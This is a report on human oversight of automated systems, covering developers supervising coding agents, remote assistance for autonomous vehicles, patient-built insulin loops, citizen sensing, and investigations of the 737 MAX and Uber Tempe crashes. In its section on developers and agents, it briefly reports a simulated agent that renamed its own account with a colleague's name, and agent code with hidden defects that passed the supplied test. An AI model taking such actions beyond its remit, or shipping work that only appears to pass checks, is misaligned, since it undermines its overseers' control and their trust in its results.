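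Managers often said that the tools improved their decisions. But 28% were concerned that it was unclear who would be accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% that they couldn't easily follow the tool's logic. A manager who can't follow the logic may be allowed to overrule the software but unable to give a good reason for doing so. The survey records managers' opinions, so it can't show whether the decisions improved or whether the workers would agree.

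The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across the 27 EU countries. In the results, published in 2025, 37% said their working hours were digitally monitored, and 36% said the same of when they entered and left the workplace. These shares are not directly comparable with the OECD's higher ones, because the OECD survey counts firms rather than workers. A firm with 1,000 employees counts as a user in that survey even if its software monitors only 50 of them.

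Neither kind of figure directly measures how much discretion workers have. An electronic time clock records when someone arrives but leaves them free to decide how to do the job. A system that dictates each movement leaves much less freedom, although Alibaba's packers still rejected some of the boxes that software chose. Surveys would reveal more about discretion if they included a question about what happens to a worker who ignores an instruction.

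### Developers and their software agents

Software developers who use AI agents have far more control over the systems they oversee. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 developers, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers oversaw agents from set-up to final review, but aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One shortcut was to treat passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

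That shortcut is risky because the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the supplied test. It is also understandable when people have deadlines and find agents' code hard to review. Like the researchers, 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to take part. All 17 used agents regularly, so less experienced people probably struggle more. The interviews can't show how many errors got through.

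*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), by Melissa Pan and colleagues, reports a survey of people who build agents. Among 86 deployed systems, about two-thirds ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in. That share may well have fallen since then, because agents can now work alone for much longer.

The number of steps is a crude measure of independence. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes while trying to get information from a colleague in a simulated company. Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent. It gave its own account the colleague's name, and it sent its question to the wrong person. It then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A person who checked every tenth step would have spent most of their time confirming that the agent was still waiting. Requiring approval for account changes would have meant a single check,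 just before the agent renamed its account.

### Comparing the jobs

| Work | Preparation | What sets the pace | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Driving licence and company training, about 60 days at Motional | Requests from vehicles | Usually gives advice that software can reject |
| Depot worker | A week of training, in one worker's case | Cars returning to the depot | Prepares cars and passes some problems on |
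| Control-room operator | Knowledge of a particular network | Alerts and events | Can usually act on the system directly |
| Developer with an agent | Often years of programming | Mostly the developer, within deadlines | Can restrict the agent, change its plan or reject its work |

Developers can change the conditions under which they oversee an agent. Remote assistants mostly answer questions someone else designed, and they can't slow down the requests, though they can log out. If the prompt in Austin was confusing, the worker who answered it could report the problem, but only Waymo could rewrite the prompt. Pay is hard to compare because these sources give only one wage, the depot worker's $29 an hour.

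The companies' letters also leave out how often remote workers are wrong. Motional wrote that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility treated that question as confidential, and Zoox referred to its public crash reports. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's programme in 2025, but by Waymo's description it examined training, procedures and whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving. Measuring an error rate would require comparing a sample of the workers' answers with what was on the road.

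New rules in California will fill only part of the gap. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists standards for training remote staff and a requirement to report immobilised vehicles. The state counts a vehicle as immobilised if it stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. This excludes cars that stop, receive advice and continue by themselves, including when the advice is to pass a school bus.

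## Cases in which users and citizens shaped the system

The worker who answered Waymo's prompt about the school bus could not have rewritten the prompt. Similarly, most of the residents, packers and merchants in the earlier studies could override what a system did but had not chosen its purpose. Residents who write their own automation rules have more influence, though only within what a manufacturer's devices allow. In a few cases, people outside the company have decided what the system should do, and the best documented of these began with patients.

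### An insulin loop that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to dose themselves. Too little insulin damages the body, while too much can lower glucose so far that they lose consciousness. An automated insulin delivery system handles dosing with a control loop in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm (often on a phone) calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The algorithms adjust delivery every 5 to 10 minutes, according to *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review.

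Insulin from a pump acts slowly, so a loop that waits for glucose to rise after a meal responds late. Most systems are therefore "hybrid", meaning that the patient announces each meal, usually by estimating its carbohydrates, and takes a dose for it. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fully closed-loop systems* that the patient also has to tell the system about exercise or illness and deal with failed equipment.

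Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that linked an older insulin pump to a glucose sensor before anyone could buy such a system. The Hospitalist (2022) reports that in 2015 they made the code and all related materials open to anyone who wanted to build one. Other patients and relatives built systems too, and versions for ordinary phones followed. When users asked for help with high glucose after meals, the developers added two features. One gives very small extra doses of insulin early on, and the other lets the algorithm respond quickly to a rise in glucose without being told to expect it. The same group of people thus chose the system's goal, wrote its rules and experienced its effects.

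Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a version of this software in the CREATE trial. They randomly assigned 48 children and 49 adults to either the open-source system or a pump and sensor without automated dosing. The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Over 24 weeks, this share rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the control group. After adjustment, the system's advantage was 14 percentage points, or 3 hours 21 minutes a day, with a margin of error from 9.2 to 18.8 points. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

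The trial provides strong evidence that the patients' algorithm works. Lewis was one of the researchers, and participants knew which treatment they had, but expectations could not easily influence the glucose sensor readings. The trial did not compare the system with a commercial closed loop. It also used a modified app and a pump not yet on the market, so it did not test whether people can assemble a system themselves.

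Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, came closer to answering that question. They followed 558 people who had started using Loop, another open-source system, on their own or with materials from its community. Over six months, the share of time that participants' glucose was in the target range rose from 67% to 73%. However, the study had no control group, and the participants were probably more diligent than most patients, since their glucose was already fairly well controlled on average.

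### Dropping the meal announcements

Someone who eats three meals a day and has to announce each one to an automated insulin delivery system makes more than a thousand announcements a year. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people stop. The researchers gave adults an open-source system and had them announce meals for 12 weeks. They then randomly assigned 36 of the 73 participants to stop for another 12 weeks, while the rest continued.

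In the last two weeks, people who had stopped announcing meals spent 66% of their time in range, compared with 69% for the others. The adjusted difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse than announcing meals. However, the margin of error allows for a loss of up to an hour and a half a day. Patients would differ on whether avoiding carbohydrate counting is worth that loss. The trial also excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. In an earlier pilot at a camp, 16 adolescents spent 80% to 83% of their time in range whether they counted carbohydrates, announced meals roughly or announced nothing, but each condition lasted only three days.

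Companies are also developing systems that need no meal announcements. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of one such app, CamAPS HX, in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. They spent 52.8% of their time in the target glucose range with the app and 37.7% with conventional treatment. One participant had severe low glucose during the app period, while the algorithm wasn't running. The pump maker MiniMed has presented its own fully closed-loop algorithm, according to Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026). As of January 2026, no company had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements, so patients outside a trial could get such a system only from open-source software.

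Dropping the announcements has a drawback similar to those Bainbridge described. Lal and colleagues note that people who rarely have to tell the system anything find it harder to remember when they need to, for example before exercise. Some may even exercise less because exercise now requires more attention than other activities.

Open-source users can decide at each meal how much to announce to the system, which lets them move between levels of automation. Most commercial systems offer fewer adjustments, and many companies keep their algorithms secret. Manufacturers argue that standard settings are easier to use. They also sell products that regulators have cleared, whereas most open-source users take responsibility for an uncleared device and get help from volunteers in online forums.

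The US Food and Drug Administration also cleared Tidepool Loop, whose algorithm came from this patient community, although *Closed-loop therapy* still listed a cleared system based on Loop as not yet on sale. Patients' influence on other companies' products is harder to determine, because a company that later releases a similar feature may have developed it independently.

### A planned district in Toronto

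No one can redesign a city district alone, the way patients could try a new algorithm on themselves. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked public participation in planning on a ladder that runs from manipulation to citizen control. In *Being a 'citizen' in the smart city*, Cardullo and Kitchin (2018) adapted the ladder to cities that rely on sensors and data, using Dublin as their case. Information, consultation and placation are near the middle of their nine-rung "scaffold". On these rungs, people learn about a plan, comment on it or make suggestions while others decide. The higher rungs are partnership, in which citizens negotiate and help produce proposals, then delegated power and citizen control.

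In October 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won the competition to develop Quayside, 12 acres of Toronto's waterfront, with the public agency Waterfront Toronto. The district was to use sensors and data throughout. *‘Built from the internet up’* (Chantry, 2022) used Cardullo and Kitchin's scaffold to rank eight schemes that the partners ran for the public before Sidewalk Labs published its plan in June 2019.

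| Scheme | Who took part | Highest rung reached |
|---|---|---|
| Residents Reference Panel | 36 people chosen by a lottery that took account of Toronto's demographics | Partnership |
| Fellows Program | 12 young people out of 660 applicants | Partnership |
| Small Grants Program | Academics in Ontario with a student assistant | Partnership |
| Design Jams | People invited through local organisations | Placation |
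| Summer Kids Camp | Children, recruited with help from community groups | Placation |
| Roundtables, Town Hall and Neighbourhood Meetings | Anyone who came | Consultation |

The table makes the schemes look more participatory than they were, because Chantry ranked each by its best activity. Only one of the Residents Reference Panel's five activities reached partnership. One member complained in a minority report that the panel never got to hard questions about data because Sidewalk Labs kept choosing safer examples, such as potholes. Another wrote that, after their last meeting, members learned from the *Toronto Star* of a proposal to divert tax revenue to the company to pay for infrastructure. The partners did not have to adopt any of the panel's recommendations, and its power over the plan was closer to placation than to partnership.

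The developers described these schemes as "extensive consultation and collaboration" and spent 18 months on them before publishing the plan. Supporters in the press saw Quayside as a chance to make cities greener and try new technology. A developer could fairly argue that it can't promise to build whatever 36 people recommend before anyone knows the cost, and that a public agency had the final decision. Neither point explains why the panel spent its time on potholes. Chantry worked mainly from the project's own summaries, so the study can't show how much influence residents had in private conversations.

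Outside these schemes, about thirty Torontonians led a campaign called #BlockSidewalk, which argued that Sidewalk Labs' involvement did not serve the public interest. The company abandoned the project in May 2020 and blamed economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The opposition may have made the project slower and riskier, but the cancellation doesn't prove that residents stopped it. Because the project ended early, nobody knows how many of the residents' proposals the company would have carried out.

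### Noise in a Barcelona square

Barcelona's council wanted to avoid depending on technology companies. Under Mayor Ada Colau, it promoted "technological sovereignty", according to Adrian Smith, who studies technology and society. The city's sensor platform, Sentilo, collects data on noise, air quality, temperature and the movement of people and bicycles. The council argues that any other city can adapt the software because it is open-source. Public control of this kind gives more power to officials than to a vendor, but residents may have no more say than before.

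In 2017 more than 40 people who lived around Plaça del Sol, a square popular with late-night drinkers, joined a project called Making Sense to prove how loud the square was. They installed 25 sensors on balconies and in flats. Making Sense reported on its website that average evening noise stayed above 70 decibels until midnight, with some peaks above 85 between 2 and 5 a.m. The residents then discovered that Sentilo already had a noise monitor in the square, but the council had not publicised its readings. Officials at first questioned the residents' competence, although the city's own data also showed a problem.

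The residents took their data to the council and held an assembly in the square to discuss solutions. Police began moving people on at 11 p.m., refuse lorries came in the morning instead of the small hours, and plant boxes covered the steps where people used to sit, according to the BBC's *Tomorrow's Cities*. The data seem to have mattered, since residents had complained for years without success. But the campaign also brought neighbours together and attracted attention, so it's impossible to say how much the decibel readings contributed.

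The measures did not solve the problem. Five years later, Plaça del Sol was one of 13 places where official meters found night noise consistently about 3 decibels over the limit, according to Barcelona City Council's *New measures to cut noise pollution in areas where levels are highest* (2022). Without comparable readings from before the measures, nobody can tell whether the square had become quieter.

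On Cardullo and Kitchin's scaffold, Sentilo by itself offered residents little more than information. The neighbours came close to citizen control of their own measurements, but they could only propose changes to the square, which counts as placation, or at best as partnership while they negotiated. Participation in Toronto reached a similar rung at its highest. The main difference is that the people of Plaça del Sol chose the problem, whereas Toronto's panel worked within an agenda that the developers had helped to set.

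Jennifer Gabrys, who leads research on citizens' use of sensors, told the BBC that giving people tools to collect data can be a "perfunctory gesture" to make smart-city projects more acceptable. The sensors in Plaça del Sol came from an earlier kit that people had bought to measure pollution at home. Many buyers found the kit hard to install, and those who succeeded stopped using it because the readings served no common purpose.

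### Radiation after Fukushima

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, volunteers in Japan from a new group, Safecast, attached a homemade Geiger counter to a car and found that radiation differed sharply even between neighbouring streets (The Japan Times, 2018). A citywide average can't show these differences. By March 2016, the group had published more than 43 million readings, according to Brown (2016), in *Safecast*.

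In *Safecast*, Bonner (2026) writes that the group's radiation monitoring forced Japan to change its policies on evacuations and public information. Bonner helped run Safecast, and the evidence for this claim is thin. In AFP's *'Citizen scientists' track radiation seven years after Fukushima* (2018), another member, Pieter Franken, says that the group's data mostly match official measurements and that the group helped the government see the value of openness. If the readings mostly matched, they gave officials little reason to redraw an evacuation zone. Their main value was probably that people could look up their own street or school and check the government's figures.

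Other groups' relations with the authorities varied. Kenens, Van Oudheusden and colleagues (2020), in *Science by, with and for citizens*, describe one group in Iwaki that got permission to take measurements at schools and another in Minami Soma that chose not to deal with its local government at all. In 2011 a town in Tochigi Prefecture used information from citizens' groups when it began decontaminating schools and nurseries, before the national government had issued standards. Citizens' data clearly affected an official decision there, but such cases seem to have been rare.

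Citizens had a larger effect on the government's own sensors. In March 2018, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority announced that it would remove 2,400 of the about 3,000 radiation-monitoring posts in Fukushima Prefecture (The Asahi Shimbun, *Locals opposed to removal of most dosimeters in Fukushima*). The posts had malfunctioned nearly 4,000 times and cost 500 million yen a year to repair. A group of mothers petitioned the authority to keep them, but it refused (The Japan Times, 2018).

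The authority then held 18 public meetings, with a total attendance of 652, and received written opinions from four cities and eleven local councils. In May 2019 it decided to keep the posts for the time being. *リアルタイム線量測定システムの配置の見直しに係る今後の方針について* (2019), the Nuclear Regulation Authority's paper announcing the decision, says that its technical view had not changed and that its portable monitors were sufficient for the area. It changed its decision because people objected, many of them out of anxiety about radiation.

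### Who gets to take part

These cases are well known because they succeeded or caused a public dispute, so they can't show how often such efforts succeed. They do show that patients can design a working medical device and that residents can change a regulator's plans, and they suggest what makes success more likely.

People needed access to the system or its data. Lewis needed a pump that her algorithm could control, and the neighbours in Plaça del Sol had to collect their own data before they learned that the city had any. A legal right to data from one's own devices would make such access depend less on luck. People also needed time. Toronto's panel ran for about a year, and many of Japan's measuring groups needed months to raise money and obtain equipment.

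The cases differed most in how much power people had to put a decision into effect. A patient can change the settings on their own pump without a council's approval. The residents of Plaça del Sol needed the city to act, and in Fukushima the support of elected councils probably gave the petition more weight. In Toronto, the residents' panel could not refuse the plan, although Waterfront Toronto, which controlled the land, could have done so.

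A common objection is that participation mainly serves people with unusual skills and plenty of free time. Safecast's upload figures support this as a description of who does the work. About 360 volunteers had uploaded data by 2016, and the most active tenth, some 36 people, had supplied 90% of it.

But many more people can benefit from the work than take part in it. Anyone can read Safecast's map, and the participants in CREATE, some as young as seven, used an algorithm that others had written. Lal and colleagues add that many people without technical backgrounds have built their own insulin systems with help from other users. They argue that a technical background matters less than having time for the set-up and being willing to use a device that regulators usually haven't cleared. Lewis is one of these researchers too, and their evidence shows that people can succeed without a programmer's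 training. It doesn't show that most patients could, because surveys of users miss those who gave up or never heard of these systems.

Decision-making by a few people is less of a problem when the results fall mainly on those who choose to accept them. A patient who dislikes the open-source algorithm can decline to use it. The young people whom police move on from Plaça del Sol at 11 p.m. have no such choice, and the noise may move with them to residents near the next square. A few dozen neighbours can show that their square is too loud, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide for everyone who uses it. Toronto's panel was chosen by lottery, which gave it a better claim to speak for a whole city, but it could not make the developers heed its views.

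## Investigations of failures in which people could not take control

When an automated system fails, the people nearest to it may have only minutes or seconds to act, whereas the residents of Plaça del Sol had years to persuade their council. Their options in that time depend largely on choices that designers and managers made long before. Investigators can often reconstruct those choices because aircraft and test cars record what the sensors measured, what the software did and how people responded.

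### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. MCAS used only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

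On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20° higher than the right one. As the plane took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the plane is about to stall, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. They could hardly have known why the nose-down movements had stopped, because Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots, according to a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

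The pilots could have stopped it by using two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser, then moving the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before. According to the House committee's staff, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the other two what to do. Even with that help, the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening. After landing, the captain wrote down the speed and altitude warnings but not the use of the cutout switches, so the next crew took off without knowing that the switches had worked.

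The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, had more information. Boeing had described MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months earlier, the NTSB noted in its comments on Ethiopia's final report. However, Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had required only written instructions for pilots, not formal training. Soon after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right sensor's, probably because a bird had broken off its vane. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them.

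Switching off the stabiliser's motor stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser tilted, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The first officer tried the hand wheel and said it wasn't working. At high speed, the force of the air on the stabiliser can make the wheel very hard to turn. About half a minute before impact, the crew seem to have switched the motor back on. They used it for two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

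Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, correct it at once and follow a memorised procedure. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating a faulty sensor, so the test pilots were not distracted by a shaking control column or conflicting instruments. The simulated movement was at most 0.6°, but the final design allowed 2.5° at low speed. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two categories below the worst.

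Boeing had evidence that this was too optimistic. According to the House committee's staff, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. An alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering planes after it learned this.

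Investigators still disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed. The NTSB maintains that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures, and France's investigation agency, the BEA (2023), also asked for a fuller analysis of their performance. Boeing can still deserve severe criticism, because a surprised crew may be unlikely to manage a recovery that is possible for a well-prepared one. The NTSB itself found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Mica Endsley, who ran an experiment on people who lose an expert system's help, told Congress that the NTSB and a joint review by aviation authorities had both cited neglect of human factors.

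### A test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator.

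| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has detected nothing | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
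| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

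Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no sound or light to alert her. If the car could still avoid a crash after that, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, without using its full permitted braking to soften the impact.

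The recorded speeds allow an estimate of how much the delay affected the speed at impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. The software limited braking to 7, although the tyres could manage about 9 on that road. Braking at 7 straight away would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software had a second limit, on how quickly braking could increase, and under that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have achieved little, and Uber later raised the second limit fourfold as well.

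The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations in the woman's movements, the factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test with a dummy also found that the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

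The operator could have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

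The NTSB calls this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who supervise a reliable machine stop watching it closely, but that is only part of the explanation. The show began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached the public road, so her attention didn't simply fade during a dull drive. She may have become complacent over her 73 earlier trips on that route, but she also broke a clear rule against using a phone.

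Uber had reason to expect this. In the ten months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Its test cars had originally carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars, which removed the colleague most likely to object if an operator watched a television show.

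### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents and their press coverage to ask who takes the blame when people and machines share control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, a professional community of ethnographers, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system. This can happen by accident or by design. The idea combines the claim that the person had little control with the claim that they received too much blame.

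The Lion Air crew fit both parts well. They had cutout switches but didn't know that the software they were fighting existed, and critics still questioned the competence of both airlines' pilots. The House committee's staff point out that the Lion Air captain and first officer had each flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. The Ethiopian crew fit the first part less well, because they had received some information and used the right switches, but they had too little training and couldn't turn the wheel.

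Blaming the pilots didn't protect Boeing for long. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide, and official investigators traced the crashes to its design. A moral crumple zone may protect a manufacturer best in the first weeks after an accident, when the public knows what the operator did but not yet what the engineers assumed. It may also work better for accidents that are never investigated this well.

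In Tempe, the operator could have taken control, since she had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Despite these other causes, the criminal blame fell on the operator. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

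It is reasonable to hold the operator responsible and still object to that outcome. She chose to watch a show while supervising a heavy vehicle, and it would be odd to excuse her because others might have done the same. But an employer also makes a choice when it relies on a lone monitor, knows that monitors use their phones and doesn't check. Punishing the operator may deter others, but it doesn't restore the second crew member or the Volvo's automatic braking. Uber restored both after the crash and began monitoring its operators' attention in real time.

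### When the person is a customer

Failures of household devices rarely lead to an official investigation, so the evidence comes mostly from the companies and their customers. These failures are less deadly than the crashes, but they show more clearly what it is like to have no control.

In August 2022, Xcel locked customers in Colorado out of their thermostats. The utility was short of power because of hot weather, heavy use of air conditioning and an unexpected outage in Pueblo, and the equipment worked as it intended. Customers could see from a message on the display what was happening, and they had hours to act, but Xcel had disabled the dial.

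Xcel replied that customers had joined voluntarily and been paid, and that this was the first such lockout in the programme's six years. That is a fair defence of rare lockouts but a weaker one of allowing no exceptions, because the utility couldn't tell whether the person in an overheated bedroom was healthy or frail. Xcel could also have allowed overrides and kept much of the benefit. If the homes were alike and a fifth had opted out, it would have kept four-fifths of the reduction in demand.

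Owners of Eight Sleep's smart beds lost control for a different reason. The beds heat and cool the sleeper with water, and they relied on Amazon's cloud service to relay commands from a phone. On October 20, 2025, during the middle of the night in the United States, an automated system at Amazon deleted the address of an important database in Virginia, which disrupted thousands of online services. Some owners reported that their beds were stuck at an uncomfortable temperature or in a raised position. They could feel the problem, owned the beds and had time to act, but the app couldn't send commands to the beds.

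Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company soon released a mode in which the phone controls the bed directly over Bluetooth. Such a quick fix suggests that a local connection had been feasible all along. Until then, the main fallback was to unplug the bed, which was safe but also stopped the heating or cooling the customer had paid for. Amazon's recovery also depended on people, because its software couldn't repair the missing address and engineers had to restore it by hand.

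On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that this was right. Confirming takes little effort when one light fails, but when hundreds fail together, the requests form a queue and cars waiting at junctions block the traffic behind them. Remote workers could have helped but couldn't respond to every car in time, and passengers couldn't drive the cars themselves even when they could see that the way was clear.

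Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Legislators' staff counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, which is consistent with Waymo's figure, but the two numbers can't be combined into a failure rate because junctions and stops are different units. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. The cars can then request help less often during power cuts, when people are least able to respond.

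### Four things people lacked

In each of these cases, people lacked information, time, authority or a working manual control, and sometimes more than one of these. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a better warning message wouldn't have helped Xcel's customers, and the Lion Air crew didn't need a right to override because they already had one.

| What was missing | Clearest case | Remedy | Main cost |
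|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lion Air | Tell operators what the automation can do, and identify the failed part | Training, and more alerts to design and test |
| Time | San Francisco | A safe default that doesn't wait for a person | Some wrong or unnecessary actions |
| Authority | Colorado | An override that the company can't withdraw, or only within published limits | A less dependable response in an emergency |
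| Working manual control | Smart beds | A local control that works without the network | Extra hardware, security and testing |

Providing useful information is difficult because adding warnings can make things worse. The Lion Air pilots had several alerts, but none named the faulty sensor. That sensor had also triggered the shaking of the control column, which falsely warned of a stall. The NTSB therefore recommended tools that help pilots identify the most urgent action when many alerts appear at once. It also asked manufacturers to test their assumptions about pilots with all the alerts that a real fault would trigger. Such tests need more simulator time and may show that an inexpensive design isn't good enough.

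If there is too little time for a person to act, the machine needs a safe response of its own. Boeing's redesign of MCAS partly takes this approach. AirlineRatings reports that MCAS now uses both sensors, activates only once in response to a false reading and has a limit on how far it can push. Boeing describes the use of both sensors as its most significant change. The drawback is that MCAS has to stay off when the sensors disagree, since two readings can't show which one is wrong, and the pilots then fly without its help. Uber's earlier braking risked more false alarms. The company reported no increase, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

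Authority to override the thermostat is technically the easiest to provide because the dial is already there, but it leaves the company less certain how much electricity use will fall. A utility that has to prevent a blackout may need reductions it can count on. If residents could always override, the utility might have to cut off whole districts instead. As a compromise, it could be allowed to withdraw the ordinary override if it never set thermostats above a published maximum temperature and exempted homes where heat is a medical danger.

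Any device that can harm or trap someone should be required to have a manual fallback, the remedy that designers most often treat as an afterthought. The fallback should work when the network, the company's servers and the main software have all failed, it should be within reach of the person affected, and it should work in the conditions that make it necessary. The 737's hand wheel met the first two requirements, but the Ethiopian crew needed it when the plane was flying too fast for them to turn it. Testing a fallback on a parked plane, or on a bed with a good internet connection, would miss this kind of failure.

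Not every fallback has to restore full control. Switching off is enough for a heated bed but not for a medical pump, and a car that stops in the middle of a junction may only replace one danger with another. Local controls also create new risks. A button that opens a smart lock without the network helps a resident during a power cut, but if it is outside the door, a burglar can use it too. People also have to practise any fallback that requires skill, which takes a household a few minutes a year, while an airline needs many hours of simulator time.

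### Rescues that leave no report

Investigations start from failures, so they give a distorted picture of how well people and machines usually perform. Suppose an aircraft fault occurs 200 times and crews recover in 190 cases. Investigators will write ten reports, all about crews who failed to save the aircraft. A designer who read only those reports might conclude that crews are useless against this fault and replace them with software. If the software handled 90% of the faults, the number of crashes would double to 20.

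The flight before Lion Air's crash nearly went unnoticed. Its crew overcame the fault, landed safely and filed an incomplete report. People know about their success mainly because the next crew died. If a mechanic had replaced the sensor overnight, the episode might have remained just a report of disagreeing instruments.

Uber's records show that its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the fatal Tempe crash. In one of them, an operator took the wheel to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had strayed into the car's lane, and hit a parked car instead. The operator probably prevented a worse collision, but the incident counts as a crash. Operators also told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. None of the earlier encounters was fatal, but the investigation doesn't show how often the software handled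 them alone and how often an operator stepped in.

The same bias hides what automation does well. When emergency braking stops a car short of a pedestrian the driver hadn't noticed, there is usually no injury to investigate. In 33 of Uber's 37 incidents, another vehicle hit the test car, which suggests that human drivers made many of the mistakes. The test cars may have contributed to some of these crashes, though, since 25 were rear-end collisions and a car that brakes unexpectedly is easier to run into.

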